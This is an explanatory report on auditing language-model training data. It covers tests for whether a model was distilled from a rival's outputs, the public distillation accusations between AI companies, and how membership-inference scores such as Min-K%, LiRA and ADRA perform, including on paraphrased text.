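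Rewording makes an author's style even harder to detect, because a language model that paraphrases a text tends to replace the author's habits with its own. "The committee rejected the proposal because the costs were too high" uses "the" three times in 11 words. "Because it was too expensive, the panel turned the plan down" uses it twice. One sentence is no evidence of an author's style, but a rewriting model makes changes like this in every sentence. Developers who ask for Wikipedia-style prose when they rewrite web pages are in effect asking the model to remove the original style. The plot, names and facts survive, but stylometry mostly tries to ignore those. Finding no trace of an author's style is therefore weak evidence that a developer left the author's work out.

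### When the author is a model

When a model rewrites a text, it replaces the author's writing habits with its own, and the model's habits can be evidence too. Microsoft AI says that it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation. An auditor testing such a claim needs to find out whose outputs the student model learned from, but doesn't need to identify any particular text. The auditor can also generate as much writing from a candidate teacher model as the test requires.

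The crudest check is to ask the suspect model who made it, since models sometimes give a rival's name. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leave It to the Experts* that prompting or a little fine-tuning can change the answer while leaving the distilled abilities in place. A model could also learn the wrong name from chatbot transcripts on a web page.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, instead look for a change between two versions of a model. The auditor needs the suspect, a reference model (usually an earlier one from the same family) and a list of candidate teachers. Every teacher answers the same questions, and the auditor measures the average loss of those answers under the reference and under the suspect:

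score = loss under the reference − loss under the suspect

Suppose teacher A's answers have a loss of 1.2 under the reference model and 0.9 under the suspect, while teacher B's have losses of 0.7 and 0.6. Both models predict B's answers better than A's. The score is the drop in loss from the reference to the suspect, which is 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, so the method picks A.

Rawat and colleagues tested this on students they distilled themselves. They fine-tuned four small models (1.5 to 4 billion parameters) on about 1,000 answers from one of three teachers, using two sets of questions. They kept the 19 of 24 students that improved at mathematics. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. When they used only the suspect's loss, without a reference, they identified the right teacher for 29% of the students that had learned from Llama and for none of the others.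 In one experiment, the signal appeared after 32 training examples.

The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of seven publicly released models, from a list that included nine other candidates. R1 shows its full reasoning, and when the researchers hid that reasoning and scored only the final answers, accuracy fell from 100% to zero. This seriously limits the method because several commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning or none at all. Unusual instructions to the teacher also reduced accuracy. When Llama answered in a specialised format that changes its style, the method found the right teacher for two of four students, and for three after the researchers showed the candidate teachers examples of each student's writing.

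So far the method has only identified the likeliest teacher, which assumes that the suspect learned from a teacher on the list. To test whether it did, Rawat and colleagues required the top candidate to beat the runner-up on both sets of questions by more than a threshold, which they set using other students. The table shows the results for the 19 students. For the last two columns, the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, so any teacher the test identified was the wrong one.

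| True teacher | Students traced to it | Falsely traced, threshold set with this teacher's other students | Falsely traced, threshold set without this teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The last column matches the situation of an auditor facing a new teacher, and 5 of its 19 tests (26%) identified the wrong teacher. Llama, which doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers, left too faint a signal to detect in most students. All 19 students had learned from some teacher, so the table gives no false positive rate for developers that never distilled.

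The researchers then tried the method on models whose history is disputed or unknown. For QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen group, DeepSeek-R1 was clearly the top candidate, and R1 was released between QwQ's preview and final versions. For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. For GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own open-weight model, the top candidates were DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview, which is odd if read literally. Rawat and colleagues, one of whom works at OpenAI, suggest that o1 may have influenced all of these models. For GPT-OSS, they also had to use GPT-2 XL, which they consider an unreliable reference. They call these findings a preliminary exploration, which seems right.

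The method needs token probabilities from both the suspect and the reference model, so generated text alone is not enough, although Rawat and colleagues describe it as black-box. They also leave open what would happen if one model wrote the answers and another reworded them before training.

### Training innocent models for comparison

Before accusing a developer of training on another model's text, an auditor needs to estimate how often the test would flag a model that wasn't trained on it. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, a short conference paper, estimate this by training models with and without the teacher's text. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, every suspect model started from Llama-3.2-3B, and the audit used 500 questions. They fine-tuned 50 "shadow" models on Qwen's step-by-step reasoning and another 50 on the questions' reference answers. Each shadow model saw a random half of the questions.

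For each question, the auditor measures how well every shadow model predicts Qwen's reasoning and fits a bell curve to the scores in each pool. The evidence from that question is the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihoods of the suspect's score under the two curves. On single questions the pools overlap heavily, with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.67. When Chen and Du summed the evidence over all 500 questions, the two pools separated completely.

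The suspect's p-value is the share of innocent shadows that score at least as high, with one added to the count and to the total:

p = (1 + innocent shadows scoring at least as high) / (50 + 1)

With 50 shadow models, the lowest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02, so the reported true positive rate of 1.0 at the 0.02 level is the best result the test could produce. It does not show that the test is safe at stricter levels. Even with no false alarms among 50 innocent models, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 6%.

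The test assumes that the auditor has questions the suspect trained on, which a teacher's owner might take from its logs, and that the suspect and the shadows had the same training procedure. Chen and Du acknowledge both assumptions and the cost of training a pool of shadows for a frontier model. The choice of innocent models may matter more, because they all learned from reference answers. The experiment didn't include a suspect that learned from a third model's reasoning, which would fit neither pool, so it doesn't show whether the test detects Qwen's reasoning in particular or model-written reasoning in general.

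Chen and Du also found that the evidence weakened when Qwen paraphrased its own reasoning before the student trained on it, and more so when a Mistral model did the paraphrasing. With 20 shadows in each pool, the test still flagged all of these suspects at the 0.05 level, though their scores fell in the gap between the pools. Using shadows trained on paraphrased text restored a clear separation. At least in this small setting, a paraphrased answer still carried some trace of the model that originally wrote it.

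### Other tests for distillation

Li and colleagues looked for a trace inside the student model. Some language models are mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks. The researchers' hypothesis is that a student inherits its teacher's pattern of which experts handle which kinds of text. For models whose internals they couldn't see, they trained a small mixture-of-experts model to imitate each one and compared the imitations. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, and they made 18 students, one distilled and one not for each of nine datasets. When they imitated both teacher and students, the method picked the distilled student in all nine pairs. However, a real auditor usually has one suspect model, not a pair known to contain exactly one distilled model.

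*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for identifying which teacher model a student model was distilled from. The method requires the student's weights and ordinary query access to the teachers. It generates inputs on which the student is confident, then checks which teacher responds most similarly. It beat earlier methods by wide margins, but the experiments cover only image classifiers and text-to-image models, so they don't show whether it works on chatbots.

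Token probability deviation instead tests whether a particular question was in the distillation data. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, noticed that distilled models produce more near-certain tokens when they answer questions from their training set. Their score takes the first 300 tokens of the answer and averages (1 − p)^0.6 over those with probability p below 1. Two such tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9 give a score of about 0.16. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 give about 0.48, and this higher score suggests that the model had not trained on the question.

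This method needs token probabilities and the question, but not the teacher's answer. On the largest student, which has 32 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.92 for one dataset but only 0.73 and 0.65 for two others. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught 47% of the first dataset's members. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned these students themselves and drew members and non-members from the same dataset. The method could help with a benchmark-contamination claim, but it doesn't identify the teacher.

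### Public accusations

When AI companies accuse rivals of distillation, the evidence they describe comes mostly from their own servers. OpenAI has raised the problem since early 2025, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security.

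The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases from other firms that had seen the same activity. It says the metadata led it to specific DeepSeek researchers, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These claims are fairly specific, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic's post describes the logs without reproducing them.

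Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's technology.

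Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights in July. Days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop it, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post article *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. By September 30 OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

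On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese firms in a joint advisory, which lists the American models each firm targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless the next day and said distillation is a common and neutral technique that US companies use too. The second argument is a reason to permit distillation, but it does not show whether the six firms did what the advisory alleges.

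Server logs can show that somebody collected a model's outputs, but not that those outputs ended up in a training corpus. Behavioural tests of the suspect model can give evidence that it was trained on them, but not of how the developer got them. Anthropic says that some labs secretly sent their own users' requests to Claude and kept the answers, and that some buy transcripts from resellers. A developer that bought transcripts might never have opened an account with the company whose model produced them.

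Kimi K3's weights are public, so outsiders can compute its loss on any text. But they don't have Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic tries to keep distillers from extracting. Without full reasoning, the reference-based method failed completely on DeepSeek-R1's students. Anthropic has the reasoning, the logs and the same public weights, so it is much better placed than any outside auditor to run a test like Chen and Du's.

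## How does membership inference work, and how well?

Membership inference starts from how well a model predicts a text. A low loss may mean only that the text is easy to predict, so most methods try to estimate how well the model would have predicted it without training on it.

### Scores from a single model

The simplest score is the average loss itself, over a text's n tokens with probabilities p:

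loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p

The auditor flags texts whose loss falls below a threshold. This wrongly flags repetitive writing, so a later score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program:

score = loss / zlib size

A page that repeats one sentence fifty times has a very low loss, but it also compresses to almost nothing, so the ratio of loss to compressed size stays high and the auditor doesn't flag it.

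Min-K% scores a text by its average loss over only the K% of tokens with the lowest probability. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and training on the text raises those probabilities. The table shows the calculation for a ten-word passage, with invented probabilities and each word treated as one token.

| Word | Probability without training on the passage | Loss | Probability after training on it | Loss |
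|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| ferry | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| left | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| late | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| because | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| a | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| winch | 0.002 | 6.2 | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| had | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| jammed | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| overnight | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 3.0 |

With K at 20, the score uses only the two least likely words, "ferry" and "winch". Their average loss falls from 5.4 to 3.9. The average over all ten words falls only from 2.6 to 2.3, because the losses on the other eight did not change.

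Min-K%++ also considers what else the model expected at each position. It replaces each token's log-probability with

z = (ln p − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all possible next tokens, weighted by the model's own probabilities. It then averages the lowest K% of the z values, and a higher average suggests a member. Suppose the true word has a probability of 0.2. If the model gave the other 0.8 to a single rival word, z is −2, because the model expected something else. If it spread the 0.8 evenly over 80 words, z is +2, because the true word was by far its best guess. Plain loss treats the two cases identically.

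ReCaLL measures how much an unrelated passage disturbs the model. The auditor places a text known to be outside the corpus in front of the candidate and computes

score = log-likelihood with the prefix / log-likelihood without it

The hypothesis is that the prefix disrupts predictions of members more than of non-members. If a member's loss rises from 2.0 to 2.4 and a non-member's from 2.0 to 2.1, the scores are 1.2 and 1.05. According to *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026), the original paper used a specially selected prefix that boosted its results.

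### Scores that compare models

As in Rawat and colleagues' distillation test, an auditor can use a reference model, here a similar model that did not train on the text. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, who also test a method that trains the model to reproduce the candidate text, define the score as

score = loss under the target − loss under the reference

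Subtracting logarithms is equivalent to dividing, so this compares the two models' probabilities as a ratio. If a legal clause is easy for both models to predict, the difference is close to zero. A clearly negative difference suggests the target trained on the text, provided the two models differ in little else.

The likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, replaces the single reference with many shadow models, as Chen and Du's distillation test did. Each trains on a random half of a pool of texts, so about half of them have trained on any given text. The auditor fits a bell curve to each group's losses and computes

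Λ = p_in(target's loss) / p_out(target's loss)

where p_in is the height of the curve for models that trained on the text and p_out the height of the curve for the others. For example, suppose losses average 2.0 for models that trained on a text and 2.2 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A target with a loss of 2.0 is then about 7.4 times as likely under the first curve. Each text gets its own pair of curves, so an easy text has no advantage over a hard one. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) calls LiRA the gold standard for high-precision inference but notes that it needs hundreds of shadow models.

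### Early successes and blind baselines

The 2023 paper that introduced Min-K% also introduced WikiMIA, a benchmark that treats Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Several methods reached AUCs of about 0.8 on benchmarks that split texts by date in this way. But articles from different years differ in their text, so the text alone can help separate members from non-members. For example, an article that mentions an event of 2022 can't be from 2016.

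*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr trained a simple classifier that counts the words in an article and never queries a language model. It identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a false positive rate of 5%, far more than the best attack proposed on the benchmark. Researchers call such a classifier a blind baseline. If a blind baseline can separate members from non-members, an attack's success on the same texts is no evidence that the attack detects training.

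In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues tried to remove the date difference between members and non-members. Their benchmark, MIMIR, draws both groups from the Pile, a public training collection, with non-members from the held-out part. They tested the attacks on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, at sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The attacks did barely better than chance. *Excess Separability* (2026) reports their two explanations, that the model trains on a very large corpus only about once and that near-duplicates make members and non-members harder to tell apart.

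Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Breadcrumbs*, ran the same scores on both benchmarks. The table shows the AUCs for one model, Pythia-6.9B.

| Score | MIMIR, Wikipedia articles | WikiMIA |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Loss / zlib size | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Min-K% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| ReCaLL | 0.54 | 0.89 |

ReCaLL appears strong on one benchmark and nearly useless on the other. Makhija and colleagues' own method uses the model's internal activations and averages an AUC of 0.85 across benchmarks. It requires the model's weights. It also learns from labelled members and non-members, so some of its success may come from differences between the two groups of texts.

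MIMIR has that weakness too. Its filter drops held-out texts that overlap heavily with the training set, so widely copied passages remain among the members but are mostly missing from the non-members. On some MIMIR splits, a word-counting classifier reached an AUC of 0.86.

Wang and colleagues split the data more cleanly. A developer shuffles its corpus before training, so the documents a model processed before a saved checkpoint come from the same mixture as those it had yet to process. They used Pythia checkpoints from late in the first pass through the Pile, and blind baselines had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51. Six published attacks on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. On the largest model, the attacks identified between 0.6% and 1.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, where guessing would identify 1%.

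### Why pre-training data is harder to detect than fine-tuning data

Developers usually pre-train on trillions of tokens, often for only one pass, or epoch, but they may fine-tune on a few thousand examples for several epochs. Both the size of the dataset and the number of epochs affect how well membership inference works. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* by running LiRA on models they trained from scratch. For a model of 140 million parameters trained on about 524,000 documents, the AUC was 0.60 after one epoch, 0.86 after two, 0.94 after three and almost 1 after thirteen. With 7 million documents, the AUC for a model of the same size was only 0.80 after ten epochs.

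The total amount of training does not explain this. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model on the same total number of tokens in two ways. One pass over the full dataset produced an AUC of 0.62, and two passes over half of it produced 0.74.

Fine-tuning data is not always easy to detect, though. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 attacks that need no labelled examples on OLMo 2, a model family whose training data the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) has published in full. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and text quality where they could. The more effective attacks averaged an AUC of 0.90 on worked solutions to school maths problems from the last training stage. On chat data from the same stage, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62, no better than their 0.62 average on ordinary web pages from pre-training. So an auditor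 has a much better chance of detecting that a developer fine-tuned on a benchmark of maths problems than on conversations.

### The strongest tests on pre-training data

When a weak attack fails, the cause might be the attack itself, or a single pass over the training data might leave little to detect. To find out which, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million web documents each. They used 128 reference models per attack because doubling that number hardly helped.

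Hayes and colleagues matched the amount of training text to the model's size, as developers usually do, and found that LiRA clearly beat guessing after one epoch, but its AUC stayed just under 0.7 at best. The AUC was 0.59 at 10 million parameters, 0.699 at 85 million, 0.69 at 302 million, 0.55 at 489 million and 0.55 at about a billion, so bigger models were not consistently easier to audit. The AUC could be higher with less training text. A model of 140 million parameters reached 0.75 after one epoch on about a million documents, roughly a seventh of the usual amount for its size. LiRA was often wrong even about the texts it scored as most likely to be members. Of the top 1,000 for one model, 287 were not in its training data, when half of all the candidates were members. Results for individual texts also varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random choices.

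A commercial model is far more expensive to copy than these were, so an outside auditor will usually have one reference model at best. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much a nearly perfect reference model would help. They repeated AI2's 50-billion-token mid-training stage (a late stage on selected data) for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. AI2 had published its own run of the same stage, with the same data in the same order, so the inserted documents were the only planned difference between the two models.

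One document from each of 4,832 pairs of new documents was inserted once into the training data. Training reduced the average loss by about 0.022 more for the inserted documents than for their partners, which is less than a tenth of the gap in the invented ferry example. Loss fell more for the inserted document in 85% of pairs, but the size of the drop varied so widely that few individual documents stood out.

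Without a reference model, the loss had an AUC of 0.52 and Min-K%++ had 0.56, and no such score caught more than 1.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. With AI2's matching run as the reference, the AUC rose to 0.77, but the true positive rate was still only 3.8%. At that rate, if one in twenty of the texts tested were members, only 17% of the flagged texts would actually be members. A more realistic reference, trained by the published recipe with the data in a different order, gave an AUC of 0.75 and a true positive rate of 3.7%. When the reference was the checkpoint from just before the stage, which anyone can download, the AUC was only 0.60.

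Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise raised the true positive rate to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of source, using non-members of that type, raised it to 31.4%. Short question-and-answer posts from Stack Exchange were the easiest to detect. With their own threshold, even the plain reference score detected 52% of those in the training data.

Repetition helped much more. The table shows results for arXiv papers inserted different numbers of times.

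| Copies in the training data | Members caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

These figures are rough, because each level had only about 100 pairs and the threshold depended on only one or two non-members. They still suggest that a widely syndicated news story is a much better target than a blog post that appeared once.

In the same experiment, arXiv papers that neither model had trained on gained about 0.042 in average log-probability because the altered run had trained on other arXiv papers. Inserting an arXiv paper itself into the training data added only another 0.023. An auditor who compares two models without also testing papers from the same field that neither model trained on could easily mistake training on similar papers for training on the paper in question, and make a false accusation.

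Commercial models also go through further training before release. After Banaei and colleagues ran AI2's full post-training recipe on both models, the AUC with the matching reference fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

None of these experiments used a frontier-scale model. OLMo-Detect tested the largest, with 32 billion parameters, and found that the attacks' average AUC rose from 0.56 at 1 billion parameters to 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion. The best attack overall was loss divided by zlib size, one of the oldest, which averaged 0.68 across training stages but 0.59 on pre-training data. Shi and colleagues report higher scores than Banaei and colleagues, perhaps partly because only Banaei and colleagues matched members and non-members on how hard they are to predict.

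The attacks' results also depended on the choice of texts. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching members to non-members, one attack's AUC changed by 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, removing the matching raised the AUC of plain loss by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib score by 0.31. ReCaLL had an AUC of 0.10 on a set of school maths problems, far worse than guessing. The problems share a rigid format, so the unrelated problem that the auditor places in front serves as an example that helps the model.

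### Who can compute these scores

All of these scores require the probabilities that the model gives to the auditor's own text.

| Score | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss / zlib size, Min-K% | The probability of each token in the text |
| ReCaLL | The same, with and without a prefix from outside the corpus |
| Min-K%++ | The probability of every possible next token at each position |
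| Reference comparison | The probability of each token, from the target and from a similar model that did not train on the text |
| LiRA | The target's loss on the text, plus dozens or hundreds of models trained in the same way, ideally half of them on the text |

Anyone can compute the first four for a model with public weights, if a suitable reference exists. Commercial interfaces offer much less. In March 2026, users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, found that GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 still returned probabilities for the tokens of their own answers. Requests often failed when users also asked for several alternative tokens. A user in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, had to switch reasoning off to get any probabilities.

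Google has withdrawn log probabilities from its Gemini 3.x models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash didn't return them when 2.5 Flash did, and was told that this was intended for all 3.x models. Neither forum discussion covers the current generation, GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

An auditor can't compute the loss on a novelist's chapter from the probabilities of a model's own answer. The auditor could try sending the chapter up to a certain word, asking for the next one, and looking for the true word among the alternatives returned. But the model might comment on the chapter instead of continuing it, and even if it did continue, a list of the top 20 alternatives would usually omit the chapter's most surprising words, which Min-K% depends on.

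## What signal remains when text was paraphrased before training?

Membership scores depend on a text's exact words. If the developer reworded the text before training, an auditor who scores the original is testing for a document that was never in the corpus.

Some signal could survive paraphrasing. Suppose a model trained on "A stuck winch held up Tuesday's sailing by two-thirds of an hour", and the auditor scores the original, "The ferry left forty minutes late on Tuesday because a winch had jammed." Training on the paraphrase may have made "winch" more likely in a sentence about a late ferry, but it probably didn't make "forty minutes" more likely. How much signal is left depends on how much wording and detail the paraphrase kept and how heavily the developer trained on it.

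### Small changes of wording

The mildest case is a text with a few words swapped. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, fine-tuned a model of 1.3 billion parameters on 100 public-domain books. They inserted an invented 100-token passage and nine altered copies of it into each book, then measured how well the original passages could be told apart from passages they had left out. The AUC was 0.90 when all ten copies were identical, 0.87 when 4 tokens were swapped in each altered copy, and 0.68 when 32 were swapped. A single copy of the passage gave 0.59.

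The altered copies helped the model learn the original even when about a third of their tokens differed. But the training data always included the original, and swapping tokens leaves the word order intact. A developer that trains only on a full paraphrase gives the model much less of the original wording and order to learn from.

### A judge, a prosecutor and an accused developer

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, tested full paraphrases with court cases in mind. They point out that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by writers over pirated books, relied on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model, but a future defendant might admit nothing.

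In this setting, a prosecutor has a suspect text and can query the model, including for token probabilities. The accused developer may have reworded any text before training on it. The judge can't see the training corpus and has to decide from a score and a fixed threshold.

They then define when a test is robust enough for this setting. Let A(x) be the test's score for text x, and T(x) a rewritten version with the same meaning. The test is robust if, for some margin ε and every rewriting T that the accused might use,

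|A(x) − A(T(x))| < ε

Two versions of a text count as having the same meaning if a similarity measure rates them as close and training on one instead of the other leaves the model about equally useful. If the scores of two such versions must differ by less than ε = 0.05, the paraphrase of a text that scores 0.58 must score above 0.53. With a threshold of 0.50, the judge therefore reaches the same verdict on both.

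This definition doesn't quite match the problem. It compares the scores of two texts on one model, so a test that gave every text the same score would satisfy it while detecting nothing. The prosecutor needs to know whether the original still scores highly on a model trained on the paraphrase, and the experiments do measure that.

Ertan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for three epochs on text from the MIMIR benchmark: arXiv papers, Wikipedia articles, web pages, medical papers and Hacker News discussions. Some copies of the model trained on the originals. Others trained on paraphrases in which one of three language models had reworded the prose but left parts such as headings and citations unchanged. A third group trained on paraphrases without those parts and with placeholders instead of names, numbers and dates.

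They always scored the original texts. They used eight attacks that query the model, including loss, Min-K%++, ReCaLL and the ratio of the model's loss to a reference model's. A ninth attack, a bag-of-words control, doesn't query the model. Its AUC stayed between 0.50 and 0.53, so vocabulary alone doesn't explain the results. The eight attacks also performed at chance on the model before fine-tuning.

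The developer's fine-tuning method made a large difference. Low-rank fine-tuning freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, while full fine-tuning updates every weight. The ranges in the table cover the five kinds of text.

| Training text | Average AUC, low-rank | Average AUC, full | Ratio attack: members caught at a 1% false positive rate, low-rank | Same, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
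| Originals | 0.66–0.69 | 0.96–0.97 | 12–20% | 100% |
| Paraphrases | 0.56–0.60 | 0.79–0.86 | 3–8% | 75–97% |
| Paraphrases without facts or structure | 0.52–0.55 | 0.63–0.73 | 1–6% | 18–60% |

The ratio attack was the strongest in both settings. On Wikipedia articles after low-rank fine-tuning, its AUC fell from 0.903 on originals to 0.752 on paraphrases and to 0.572 when the facts and structure were also gone.

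Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference is not enough on its own to prove that a developer used a text. Their low-rank results support this, but their full fine-tuning results are much harder to reconcile with it. In their discussion, they report that AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 remain after full fine-tuning, but their detailed results are mostly higher. The ratio attack had an AUC of at least 0.967 on every kind of paraphrased text and caught at least 75% of paraphrased members at a false positive rate of 1%. By contrast, Banaei and colleagues, using a nearly perfect reference model, caught only 3.8% of documents that had appeared once, word for word, in the training data.

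They reply that paraphrasing shifts the scores, so a judge can't rely on a threshold fixed in advance. This is a fair worry about a single universal threshold, but an auditor who has similar texts from outside the corpus can use them to set the threshold without knowing how the developer reworded anything. It is probably more important that three epochs of full fine-tuning on a small collection is a very favourable case for detection.

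It isn't clear what the surviving signal consists of. The paraphrases still shared some wording with the originals, scoring between 0.19 and 0.38 on a combined measure of shared words and phrases where 1 means identical. The unchanged headings and citations may also have helped the attacks. Names and numbers seem to matter less than wording. When Ertan and colleagues removed facts from the originals without rewording anything else, the average AUC after full fine-tuning was still between 0.91 and 0.95.

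They also tested whether the paraphrases were still useful for training. Three language models graded answers to 325 questions about each kind of text. After low-rank fine-tuning, the average grade was 49.5 out of 100 for models trained on originals, 52.8 for paraphrases and 49.1 for paraphrases without facts or structure, so judged usefulness did not fall meaningfully on average. This is limited evidence, because the model already scored 47.8 before any fine-tuning. Training on the originals added only 1.7 points, which suggests that the questions barely measure what the model learned from them. On Hacker News text, the version without facts or structure scored 39.3, below the untouched model's 42.1.

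The study also tried to reproduce SOFT, an earlier defence that rewords only part of the training data, and found a mistake that matters for anyone who reports a negative result. SOFT's public code saved only the small set of added weights, then loaded the original model for testing. The attacks found nothing because they ran on a model that had never trained on the texts. With the code corrected, SOFT did reduce the attacks' success, but by less than paraphrasing all of the training data.

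Auditors may be able to do better than these attacks. Ertan and colleagues suggest scoring several paraphrases of the suspect text and combining the results, but did not test this. In Chen and Du's distillation experiment, training the comparison models on paraphrased text restored a signal that paraphrasing had weakened. This suggests that auditors will do better if they can guess roughly how the developer reworded the text.

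### Training the model to reconstruct a text

The attacks above leave the model unchanged. ADRA, the active reconstruction method that Yin and colleagues introduced in February 2026, trains the model further and looks at what it then produces. It works as follows:

1. The auditor splits each candidate text into a beginning and an ending. For books, the split is at about the halfway point.
2. The model writes many continuations of the beginning, typically 32. A program scores each one by how much of the real ending's wording it contains.
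3. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make highly scored outputs more likely, updates the weights. Steps 2 and 3 repeat between 30 and 200 times.
4. The auditor asks the trained model for new continuations and flags the text if they resemble the real ending closely enough.

ADRA is based on the hypothesis that a model's weights hold traces of its training data that its ordinary outputs don't reveal. Reinforcement learning is supposed to bring these out while teaching the model little that is new. But the reward could teach the model the ending itself, which would make every candidate look like training data. ADRA therefore compares each continuation with eight endings, the real one and seven from other candidates, and rewards the best match.

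A second version, ADRA+, starts with a rough estimate p that the text is a member, taken from a score such as Min-K%:

reward = p × (best match among all eight) + (1 − p) × (best match among the seven others)

Suppose a continuation has a similarity of 0.30 to the real ending, and its highest similarity to any other ending is 0.10. The reward is 0.26 if p is 0.8 and 0.14 if p is 0.2. ADRA+ therefore pushes the model harder towards the real ending when the text looked like a member at first. This improves a good first estimate but could make a bad one worse.

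Using reinforcement learning seems to matter. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the model directly on the candidates instead, detection got worse as training continued.

To do all this, an auditor must be able to change the model's weights. That is possible with an open-weight model or the developer's cooperation, but not through an ordinary chatbot.

The next table shows AUCs for existing models, with plain loss for comparison. The harder Wikipedia set pairs articles from before and after a cutoff date to reduce the differences between them.

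| Texts and model | ADRA+, original text | ADRA+, paraphrased text | Loss, original text | Loss, paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book passages (BookMIA), Llama 2 7B | 0.784 | 0.745 | 0.606 | 0.572 |
| Harder Wikipedia set, Qwen2 7B | 0.606 | 0.566 | 0.457 | 0.474 |
| arXiv papers from Dolma3, Olmo 3 7B | 0.924 | 0.903 | 0.711 | 0.694 |

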